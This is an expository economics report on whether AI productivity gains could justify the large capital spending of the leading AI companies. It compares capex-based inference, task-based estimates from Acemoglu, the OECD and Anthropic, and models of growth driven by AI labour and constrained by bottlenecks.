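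AI sellers also have to share the benefit with companies that own something they lack, such as a laboratory, a factory or a sales network. Peterson gives the example of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose automated laboratory ran protein-making experiments proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5. The two companies reported a 40% cut in production costs for one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product derived from the work, and the companies have not published terms that would give OpenAI a royalty or an ownership share. OpenAI's broader work did not suit the robot maker Figure, which needed AI closely fitted to its machines.

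### Revenue with no productivity gain behind it

Some AI revenue only replaces what customers already spent on older software or on advertising elsewhere. OpenAI's advertising trial reached a pace of more than $100 million a year in under six weeks, according to Peterson.

If half of a $2 trillion revenue requirement came from other suppliers in this way, only the remaining $1 trillion would have to come from new benefits. If sellers kept half of those benefits as revenue, the required benefit would fall from $4 trillion to $2 trillion. The displaced suppliers' workers and equipment could also move to other work, but that gain would be slow and uncertain.

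Advertising can supply only part of the required revenue. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in May 2026 that the AI-related market in digital advertising was worth $600 billion, as Wachter and Wachter report. Capturing that entire market would cover 30% of a $2 trillion requirement and 10% of a $6 trillion one. Replacing existing software and outsourced services could bring in more revenue. But the larger the requirement, the more of it has to come from work that customers previously could not afford or could not do at all.

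### Working backwards from the spending

Wachter and Wachter's estimate does not need s, because it starts from what the five companies spend.

They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector, output depends on capital K and on productivity z, with capital earning one third of income:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, so doubling K without changing z raises output by only 26%. Companies therefore stop investing when the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its loss of value and the return investors require. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and that investors want 15%, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents a year. Solving for capital gives K = 0.76 × z.

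If investors wanted 10% instead, the answer would be K = 0.93 × z. The required return changes how much capital companies want at any given productivity, but in both cases doubling z doubles that amount. The required return therefore cancels when one compares the capital companies want before and after a jump in productivity, so capital grows at the same rate as productivity whatever return investors demand. This works only if that return stays the same. Had it fallen from 15% to 10% during the boom, companies would have wanted 22% more capital with no productivity gain. Wachter and Wachter think the required return probably rose.

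The calculation starts from 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. If that just replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, counting forecasts. In the model they build up to the new level of capital in the first year and then maintain it for three years. If productivity rises by a factor of x:

- replacing worn-out equipment in the first year costs $155 billion;
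- raising capital from $620 billion to $620 billion × x costs $620 billion × (x − 1);
- replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years costs 0.75 × $620 billion × x.

These add up to $2,452 billion when x is 2.69. Capital then rises to about $1,670 billion, and more than half of all spending goes to replacement.

This 2.7-fold rise applies to the AI sector alone. Because of how z enters the formula, the sector's TFP rises by only 93%, and additional capital accounts for the rest of the 2.7-fold increase in its output. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI sector produced 3.1% of US output before the boom, so increasing its output 2.7-fold makes the whole economy about 5% larger.

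### Three scenarios, one of them based on the spending

To go beyond that 5%, Wachter and Wachter suppose that AI productivity has a 50% chance of jumping again by the same factor in each of 2029 and 2030. The yearly figures below compound over the seven years from 2024 to 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | AI productivity, times pre-boom level | Extra US output | Extra growth a year, points | AI sector's share of output | AI investment afterwards, $ billions a year |
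|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 | 5.4% | 0.8 | 8% | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 | 19.7% | 2.6 | 19% | 1,186 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 | 58.2% | 6.8 | 39% | 3,192 |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the singularity scenario, while its abstract and tables give 58, probably because the two figures apply to different times. The 58 points assume that companies have finished adding capital after the last jump, so they are better read as where the economy would settle some years after 2030. In Wachter and Wachter's year-by-year paths, companies close only a third of the gap in capital each year, which would make output in 2030 roughly 40% higher.

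Only the moderate scenario follows from what the companies have spent. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and the investment figures do not affect them. The average across the scenarios is about 26% extra output, and about four fifths of that comes from the assumed later jumps.

The moderate scenario would also be difficult for chip sellers. It justifies everything the builders spend through 2027, but AI investment then falls from about $1,090 billion a year to $441 billion, because companies only have to replace equipment that wears out.

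### How far the inference holds

The 2.7-fold figure depends a good deal on the inputs. About 44% of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, and if spending that year only matched the 2026 forecast, the rise would be 2.4-fold. If buildings and servers last longer, losing 15% of their value each year instead of 25%, Wachter and Wachter get a 2.2-fold rise. If half of the $155 billion spent in 2022 had nothing to do with AI, the rise would be 4.4-fold, but in a sector half the size.

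The effect on the whole economy is much steadier in the moderate scenario because it depends mainly on how many dollars of capital the companies add. It stays at 5.4% in the last of these cases and is about 4.9% with the longer equipment life. The singularity scenario lacks this stability because it multiplies the same uncertain factor three times. With the longer equipment life, its extra output falls from 58% to about 39%.

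The result is weaker still if companies expected later breakthroughs. Wachter and Wachter assume that nobody foresaw the possible jumps of 2029 and 2030 while spending the money. If managers already expected a 50% chance of another jump of the same size, part of today's capital is a bet on that jump, and the formulas then give a past rise of only about 1.9-fold and extra output of about 3%. Companies that talk publicly about far more capable AI within a few years are presumably investing partly on that kind of expectation.

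Their model also counts the AI sector's sales as new output and assumes that productivity in the rest of the economy doesn't change. It therefore leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay, which would raise the total, and any sales that AI companies take from other suppliers, which would lower it.

All of this describes what managers must believe if they are investing to make their companies more valuable, but they could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then wanted. The same reasoning applied to their budgets would have implied a productivity boom in telecommunications large enough to pay for the cable.

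A race can produce the same error even if every manager judges the technology correctly. When a market may go mostly to one winner, each company builds for the share it hopes to win, and those shares can add up to more than the whole market. If the five companies' shares added up to 150%, the capital they collectively need would be a third lower than what they are building, and the implied productivity rise would be 1.8-fold. Wachter and Wachter still find a substantial rise when they calculate it separately for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor, but that shows only that each company's own hopes are high.

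The estimate could also be too low. Cautious managers invest less than a technology justifies, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices up. Wachter and Wachter also assume that the companies expect no profit beyond the required return. If they do, AI must be more productive than the calculation implies. But the five companies are building overlapping capacity for the same customers, which makes overbuilding more likely than underbuilding. The 5% is therefore better read as the gain the builders need than as a forecast, and the investment figures alone are not enough to tell whether AI will deliver it.

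## How much do estimates built up from individual tasks expect AI to add?

Economists can estimate AI's effect by listing the tasks people do at work, such as answering a complaint or checking an invoice, and adding up how much cheaper AI could make each one. These estimates range from about 0.1 to about 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Growth at the low end would leave AI's builders far short of the revenue they need, while growth at the high end would be enough in most cases.

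### Adding up tasks

If processing invoices accounts for 5% of an economy's production costs and a new tool makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can make the same things with 1% fewer resources. If it puts those resources back to work, it can make about 1% more. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that multiplying a task's share of costs by the percentage saved works for a whole economy if markets are competitive and the change is small. The calculation doesn't require tracing which firms buy from which, because the price of a task already reflects how much it contributes to everything made with it.

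For AI, economists usually split the sum into three parts:

TFP gain ≈ share of output in tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where using it pays × cost saved

Hulten's theorem is less reliable for large changes. If invoices become 90% cheaper, businesses may send many more of them, or they may spend next to nothing on invoices while chasing late payers takes up most of the day. In both cases, the 5% share would no longer be accurate.

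Task-based estimates give a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Economists convert it into yearly growth by assuming AI takes a set time to spread, usually ten years.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu applied the method to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and most later estimates start from his formula. His first version multiplied four numbers:

| Input | Value | Origin | Product so far |
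|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks AI can do | 19.9% | Ratings of American job tasks by Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | 19.9% |
| Share of those where it pays within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | The average of two experiments, which found 14% and 40% | 1.24% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Income data, weighted towards the tasks AI can do | 0.71% |

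The 0.71% is the total rise in TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The 1.24% in the row above is roughly the rise in output per hour after firms add equipment to match their higher productivity.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimated gain to 0.55%, because both experiments studied easy tasks with a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend on context and offer no such measure for AI to learn from. He later revised the estimates before and after this adjustment to 0.66% and 0.53%, but the original pair still circulates, partly through early commentary such as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). If the other inputs stayed the same, 0.66% corresponds to a labour share of about 53%.

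In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to profitably automate about 5% of tasks, raising productivity by about 0.55% and GDP by 1–1.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

Eloundou and colleagues counted a task if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, which is a reasonable test, though they applied it to the models of 2023. The 23% is a much weaker input because it comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of when it would pay to build a computer-vision system to replace people who inspect things by eye. Such a system needs its own data and engineering for each use, whereas a firm that wants help drafting letters can buy a subscription.

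The 27% is an average of two different measures. One experiment found that support staff solved 14% more customer problems per hour, and the other found that people needed 40% less time to write something. Someone who needs 40% less time produces 67% more per hour. Measuring both gains as output per hour raises the average to about 40% and the ten-year gain to about 1%. Even so, 27% fits the wider evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts typical gains at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments.

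### What others put into the formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but took the inputs from a wider range of studies. Their results run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The top of that range is about 18 times Acemoglu's figure, but the formula can come close to it without any extreme input. If AI could do 60% of tasks, was profitable to use in 80% of those and saved 40% of the labour, the formula would give 11% over ten years, or a little over one point a year.

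They also estimated, without looking at individual tasks, that AI should add 0.8–1.3 points a year if it follows the path of earlier technological revolutions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, bases its estimates on forecasts of how many firms will adopt AI, rather than on where using AI would be profitable. Its first estimate, *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), found that AI would add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4–0.9 points to labour productivity growth. An update, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), estimated that AI would add 0.4–1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, where knowledge-based services are a large part of the economy.

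The same team's *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) calculates gains separately for 65 American industries. It estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or about 1.5 points to labour productivity growth. The team's highest estimate has risen with each revision.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has an estimate much closer to Acemoglu's. Wells reports that it expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. These gains are cumulative, so the yearly boost is about 0.15 percentage points in the first decade, 0.07 points from 2035 to 2055 and 0.04 points from 2055 to 2075. The boost fades because each task gets cheaper only once.

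Two forecasts from 2023, made before there was much evidence from workplaces, shaped much of the early debate. Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade once most firms had adopted it. McKinsey expected 0.1–0.6 points a year until 2040.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets the largest result, about 20% over ten years, by multiplying the 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. The 175.1% is a projection of what larger models will do for consultants, data analysts and managers. But the calculation should use the share of cost saved, and producing 175% more per hour saves only 64% of the time. Using 64% brings the total down to about 7%. The calculation also leaves out the share of tasks where AI is worth its cost, and including Acemoglu's 23% for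 this reduces the total to under 2%.

Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, bases his estimate on how much investment in software, research and data has contributed to growth, rather than on counting tasks. His central estimate is that AI will add as much as one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a lecture by him.

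### Anthropic's estimate and its correction

In November 2025 Anthropic applied Hulten's theorem to 100,000 conversations with its AI model, Claude. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80%.

Anthropic then matched the conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. It weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the occupation's share of all wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth, if everyone used it for all the tasks that did appear within ten years and the models never improved. Software developers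 accounted for 19% of the gain.

Anthropic's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's mainly because of the time saved. Anthropic adds up the logarithms of the speed-ups, and its average saving of 80% is a fivefold speed-up, which has a logarithm of 1.6. That is about six times the 0.27 that Acemoglu uses. The tasks' share of wages accounts for another factor of about two and a half. At an 80% saving, a gain of 1.8 points a year implies that the tasks make up about 11% of wages, against Acemoglu's 4.6%.

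An 80% time saving is larger than any of the trial results Anthropic lists, which range from a 56% saving to a loss of time. Claude's estimates are based only on the conversation, so they leave out the time people spend checking and fixing the result afterwards. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates were only slightly less accurate than the developers' own, but the test measured only how well it could predict the time a person needs. If the true saving were 40%, the same calculation would give about 0.6 points a year.

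In January 2026 Anthropic corrected its estimate of 1.8 points by multiplying the time saved on each task by how often Claude succeeds at it. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for conversations in its chat app and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

The other correction was for bottlenecks, tasks that AI does not speed up and that limit how much total output can grow. A teacher might spend 20 hours a week preparing lessons and 20 hours in the classroom. If AI cuts preparation to 4 hours, the same work takes 24 hours and output per hour rises by 67%. Anthropic's original method gives 124%, based on the assumption that extra lesson plans can partly replace time with pupils.

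The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far one task can replace another. The original method sets σ at 1. When σ is 0.5, Anthropic's formula gives 67% for the teacher, the same figure as counting the hours.

| σ | Teacher's output per hour | US labour productivity, points a year | After correcting for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +67% | 0.7–0.9 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 1 | +124% | 1.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
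| 1.5 | +149% | 2.2–2.6 | – |

The 0.6–0.8 estimate is the most defensible of these for late-2025 models, because it doesn't rely on the assumption that workers can substitute one part of their job for another.

Even so, all these estimates depend on which rare tasks are counted. Anthropic's second sample had a million conversations, and it counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. Anthropic chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. A cut-off of 15 would have given roughly 5 points. The method assumes that if a few people use Claude for a task, everyone who does that task will get the same benefit.

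### The estimates side by side

The table shows every result in percentage points of yearly growth, with ten-year totals spread evenly across the decade. The last column shows labour productivity growth, calculated by dividing TFP growth by labour's share of income, about 0.6, unless the source gives its own conversion.

| Estimate | Points a year | Measure | As labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
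| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.05–0.07 | TFP | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Productivity and output | 0.15 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 0.1–0.6 | Labour productivity | 0.1–0.6 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP | 0.4–0.9 |
| Anthropic, 2026, with failures and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 | Labour productivity | 0.6–0.8 |
| OECD, 2025, most exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| Haskel, United States | up to 1.0 | Labour productivity | up to 1.0 |
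| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, from past technologies | 0.8–1.3 | Aggregate productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
| Anthropic, 2026, with failures only | 1.0–1.2 | Labour productivity | 1.0–1.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, from tasks | 0.07–1.24 (median 0.68) | TFP | 0.1–2.1 (median 1.1) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 | TFP | up to 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | just under 1.5 | Labour productivity | just under 1.5 |
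| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 | Labour productivity | 1.8 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | 1.8 | TFP | 3.0 |

### Which inputs have aged

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences between estimates to the choice of model and its assumptions. Most of the variation comes from three inputs: how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms will use it for them, and how much time it saves. Labour's share of costs hardly varies between studies.

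AI has changed a great deal since researchers measured these inputs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled people. Anthropic's January report cites METR figures of about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the report's data, and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software.

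The 27% saving is the most outdated input. It comes from people who used an early chatbot to write or to answer customers, and who stayed involved throughout. When a model works alone for hours, the person saves all the time the job would have taken, except the time spent explaining it and checking the result. On a one-day job with an hour of checking, that is nearly 90%. This saving applies only to jobs that a firm can hand over whole, and if the model succeeds half the time, the other half of the jobs must be redone.

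The figure of 19.9% of tasks is also out of date, since Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks with 2023's models in mind. The success rates in Anthropic's correction are out of date too, because by Anthropic's account it had already released a substantially more powerful model when the report appeared. When businesses sent work to Claude through their own software, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Higher success rates alone can only bring the estimate back towards 1.8 points, but new tasks could push it higher.

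Other inputs to these estimates are less out of date. A stronger model does not teach a class or fit a boiler, so bottlenecks remain, and they matter more as other work speeds up. Firms also still have to choose to use the models. Acemoglu's 23% was a poor measure of where AI is profitable to use even when he adopted it, but the right number can't be inferred from improvements in the models.

Acemoglu accepts that the answer depends on how capable AI becomes. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and he doubts that it is near. If it is near, estimates should start from what AI labour would be worth if it could do most work, rather than from individual tasks.

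### What the method leaves out

Estimates based on today's tasks leave out products that don't exist yet. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of Acemoglu's paper, lists the four ways AI can raise productivity in his framework: automating more tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His calculation covers only the first two. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter, calling them "the real pathway to true human complementarity", and gives the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. But nobody can run a trial on a product that doesn't exist, so any figure for it would be a guess. The omission is especially large for the builders, because Bain expects most of the revenue they need to come from new products.

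AI could also speed up research, the source of most long-run growth. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, call their median of 0.68 points a lower bound for this reason. But the economist Charles Jones, whose work is described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), argues that if some steps of research are hard to improve, they limit the gains from using AI on the rest. Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar result for a whole economy in which AI can automate the making of both goods and ideas. They find that slow tasks hold growth back if other tasks cannot easily replace them.

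The size of the effect depends on how much faster research becomes. American TFP has grown by less than 1% a year since the early 2000s. If AI made research 20% more productive and TFP growth rose in proportion, that would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Doubling the productivity of research would add up to one point, as much as most of the estimates in the table. New discoveries take years to become products, so little of this growth would come in time to pay for chips bought in 2026.

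Adjustment costs, by contrast, reduce the gain. The formula counts the cheaper task but not the cost of training staff, connecting software or changing how an office works, and Acemoglu points out that such costs can cancel a small saving entirely. Reorganisation can also bring gains that a list of tasks leaves out. Anthropic notes that the largest gains from earlier technologies came when firms rebuilt their operations around them. Because the costs come before the gains, leaving out both probably makes the estimates too high for the next few years and too low for later ones.

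Acemoglu includes harmful new tasks for AI, such as manipulating people online, which can raise GDP while leaving people worse off. Critics reply that he counts harmful new tasks but not useful ones. The harm doesn't affect investors until regulators or customers stop the harmful uses, because sellers earn the same from them as from useful ones.

### Would these gains repay the builders?

The table compares the extra world growth that break-even revenue requires up to 2031 with the labour productivity column above. Its first column gives the yearly revenue and the share of the benefit that sellers keep. The table omits *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* because that paper's calculation contains errors.

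| Revenue and sellers' share | Points a year needed | Covered by the middle of the range | Covered only by the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion, half | 0.5 | OECD (both), Anthropic (all versions), Haskel, Aghion and Bunel, Goldman Sachs | McKinsey |
| $3 trillion, half | 0.7 | OECD (2025), Anthropic (failures only), Haskel, Aghion and Bunel, Goldman Sachs | OECD (2024), Anthropic (failures and bottlenecks) |
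| $6 trillion, half | 1.5 | Anthropic (uncorrected) | Filippucci and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel |
| $3 trillion, a fifth | 1.8 | Anthropic (uncorrected) | Aghion and Bunel |
| $2 trillion, a tenth | 2.4 | None | Anthropic (if tasks replace each other easily) |

The estimates from Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model cover none of these cases. Five years of Acemoglu's gain, extended to the whole world, would be worth about $0.9 trillion in 2031. If sellers kept half, their revenue would be a little under $500 billion a year. That is about what the AI equipment bought from 2024 to 2026 needs to earn, including running costs, but only a quarter of the $2 trillion a year that the builders need if they keep spending at the 2026 rate. Even if customers moved half of that $2 trillion from other suppliers, the remaining $1 trillion would still require about twice Acemoglu's gain.

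The comparison is too favorable to the higher estimates for two reasons. First, most of them are for the United States, and Haskel expects a gain less than a third as large in Europe. If American customers supplied half of $3 trillion in revenue and sellers kept half of the benefit, the United States alone would need a gain of about 1.5 points a year, which only the highest estimates reach. Second, the estimates divide the gain evenly over ten years, while the builders need the money within five. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, so less than half of a ten-year gain is likely to arrive in the first five years.

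The gain that Wachter and Wachter infer from AI spending is also easier to reach than they suggest. Their moderate scenario adds about 5 points of growth between mid-2026 and 2030, or 1.0–1.25 points a year (0.8 if spread over the seven years from 2024). They say this is about ten times as large as task-based estimates, which is roughly true for Acemoglu's. But the OECD's latest ranges extend above it, and Anthropic's estimate is about the same, at 1.0–1.2 points, when corrected only for task failures.

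## What would AI labour be worth if it could do most work?

The largest claims about AI start from the pay of everyone whose work it might one day do, whereas task-based estimates start from the work it can do today. Workers receive roughly half of world output, or $50 trillion to $65 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use about $50 trillion and argue that AI able to do every job would capture much of it. The $3 trillion a year that AI's builders may need by 2031 is only 6% of that $50 trillion.

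Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Wachter and Wachter read this as 300 million extra workers, which is what ten million copies at thirty times human speed would amount to. Each would produce $175,000 a year, the average for people who do cognitive work:

300 million × $175,000 ≈ $52 trillion a year

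That is about 1.6 times the output of the United States. It is also 22 times what the AI sector produces after 2027 in Wachter and Wachter's model, and well beyond their singularity scenario. They quote Elon Musk's May 2026 forecast that the economy will probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12–15% a year.

SpaceX told investors that the AI market was worth $26.5 trillion, but $22.7 trillion of that was an estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026, not of the value of AI labour. Tom Cunningham's compilation *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a smaller claim, that AI would create around $4.5 trillion of value a year if it raised American productivity by 15% over about ten years.

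### Why the price of that work would fall

The $52 trillion figure is too high because it values all 300 million workers at what one more worker adds today. The 300 millionth would add much less, since the economy would have far more office work but the same number of nurses, builders and factories, and the same amount of land.

Suppose all 300 million work in the United States. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's two-thirds share of output. A third of American output is about $10.9 trillion, which pays for 62 million workers at $175,000 each. Adding 300 million makes cognitive work 5.8 times as plentiful. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and everything else is 0.5, the effect on output is:

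output compared with today = 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 5.8) = 1.38

Output rises by 38% (about $12 trillion), which is less than a quarter of $52 trillion. At this elasticity, the price of cognitive work falls with the square of its quantity relative to output, so the price of a year of cognitive work drops from $175,000 to about $10,000. The 300 million AI workers together earn about $3 trillion. The income of everything else, including physical work, buildings and land, nearly doubles from $21.7 trillion to $41.5 trillion because they are now scarce. Human office workers who stay in the same jobs lose most of their pay.

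If the elasticity of substitution were 1, output would rise by 80% and AI labour would earn about $16 trillion. The value of AI labour depends heavily on how well abundant cognitive work can substitute for other, scarcer inputs.

Computing went through a similar change. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. In slides from February 2026, Jones shows that income from computing is still only a few percent of American output, because the price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown.

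### Growth when machines can do the work

The calculation above holds everything except cognitive work fixed. Over several years, people would invest some of the extra output, and growth could become much faster.

Investment normally runs into diminishing returns because each worker can use only so much equipment, and investing more doesn't create more workers. If machines can do the work themselves, that limit disappears. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year without any workers, and the owners reinvest half of it in new machines. If $10 of that $20 replaces worn-out machines, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year, and so does output. Growth doesn't slow as long as each new machine is as useful as the last.

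AI could also speed up research. Better ideas make machines more productive, the extra output pays for more research, and growth accelerates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who surveyed theoretical models of this process, found that growth could become hyperbolic if AI automated both production and research. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before.

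*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates the path to artificial general intelligence. In its model, tasks are more complex the more computing a machine needs to do them, and machines take over more complex tasks each year. In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain out of reach and output grows by about 2% a year, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In two other scenarios, machines can do every task, within twenty years in one and within five in the other. Output then grows up to ten times as fast as in business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

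These results follow largely from assuming that machines will be able to do every task by a set date. Korinek and Suh also show that the boom could fail if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, because growth then eventually stops. They warn that data centre owners may earn very high returns on computing capacity while it is scarce, but no more than on any other capital once companies have built enough of it.

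In *GATE* (2025), a more detailed model from the research group Epoch AI, spending on chips and research increases the computing available to AI, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in more computing. Growth during this process is 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% a year. According to Potlogea and Ho, annual growth under the model's standard settings passes 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to do 50–70% of tasks.

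Potlogea and Ho do not take the model's dates literally, and they call its 23% growth for 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 66 times the five American companies' total capex that year. That figure is what a planner would invest for everyone's benefit, whereas companies invest for what they can earn. After Potlogea and Ho adjust for that difference and for investors' uncertainty, the ideal investment is still about 15% of world output. They think the world may be investing too little, or the model may be missing something that investors can see.

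There is good reason to doubt the model. Epoch AI acknowledges that it lets software replace people at every task, although physical work would need robots. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, lists further simplifications, including a fixed set of tasks. The model also leaves out technical progress outside AI, and including it would make growth faster.

### The case for bottlenecks

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, none of which permanently raised the growth rate. Jones thinks that AI could, but only after it has removed most bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, broke up in 1986 because of one brittle rubber seal, however good its other parts were.

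Suppose a technology makes 30% of tasks, measured by their share of costs, infinitely productive. Set the quantity of every task at 1 today. With an elasticity of 0.5, output follows this rule:

1 ÷ output = 0.3 ÷ (quantity of improved tasks) + 0.7 ÷ (quantity of other tasks)

Today both terms add up to 1. When the improved tasks become unlimited, their term falls to zero and leaves 0.7, so output is 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times what it was. An infinite improvement in almost a third of the economy has raised output by only 43%. If it covered 90% of tasks, output would rise tenfold. Jones and Tonetti give the general formula:

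output compared with today = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that becomes free and σ is the elasticity. The table applies the formula to several cases and shows output as a multiple of today's.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
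| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, so they expect free cognitive work to raise output by a little under a fifth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, gives nearly the same gain, 19%, but describes cognitive work as 50% of all inputs. With that share, an elasticity of 0.3 would give a 35% gain, so the 19% is probably based on cognitive work being half of labour's share.

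The evidence for a low elasticity is reasonable but indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4–0.5, but it covers substitution between capital and labour across the economy, and nobody has measured how well AI's work will replace other work. The right-hand column shows how much the elasticity matters, since at 0.75 free cognitive work more than triples output.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period since 1950, and used its answers to calculate how quickly machines improve relative to people. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results are preliminary. If AI continues the past pattern of the whole private economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have,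 growth is close to 10% a year by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, well above actual growth since then. American output rose by 2.2% in the year to the end of 2025, so the faster path is a less believable description of the present, though AI could still move the economy on to it later.

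### Replies to the bottleneck argument

The gain is 43% if the people and equipment that used to do the free tasks sit idle. If they move to the remaining 70% of tasks and are equally good at them, those tasks get 1.43 times as many workers and machines as before. Output then rises by another factor of 1.43, to about twice its original level. With 90% of tasks free, output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

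Workers and capital would take years to move fully, since accountants cannot quickly become electricians and offices are hard to convert into hospitals. But some would probably move over a decade or more, and the simple formula would then understate the gain.

This also helps explain why output grows so fast in Epoch AI's model despite its bottlenecks. The model's standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. At that value, making 30% of tasks free would raise output about 2.5 times if the displaced workers moved to other tasks and investment in other equipment kept pace. Spread over five years, that is growth of about 20% a year.

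Potlogea and Ho also tested the model with workers who never move, uncertain investors, and developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, which matches the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth usually still accelerated greatly when they made tasks even harder to substitute.

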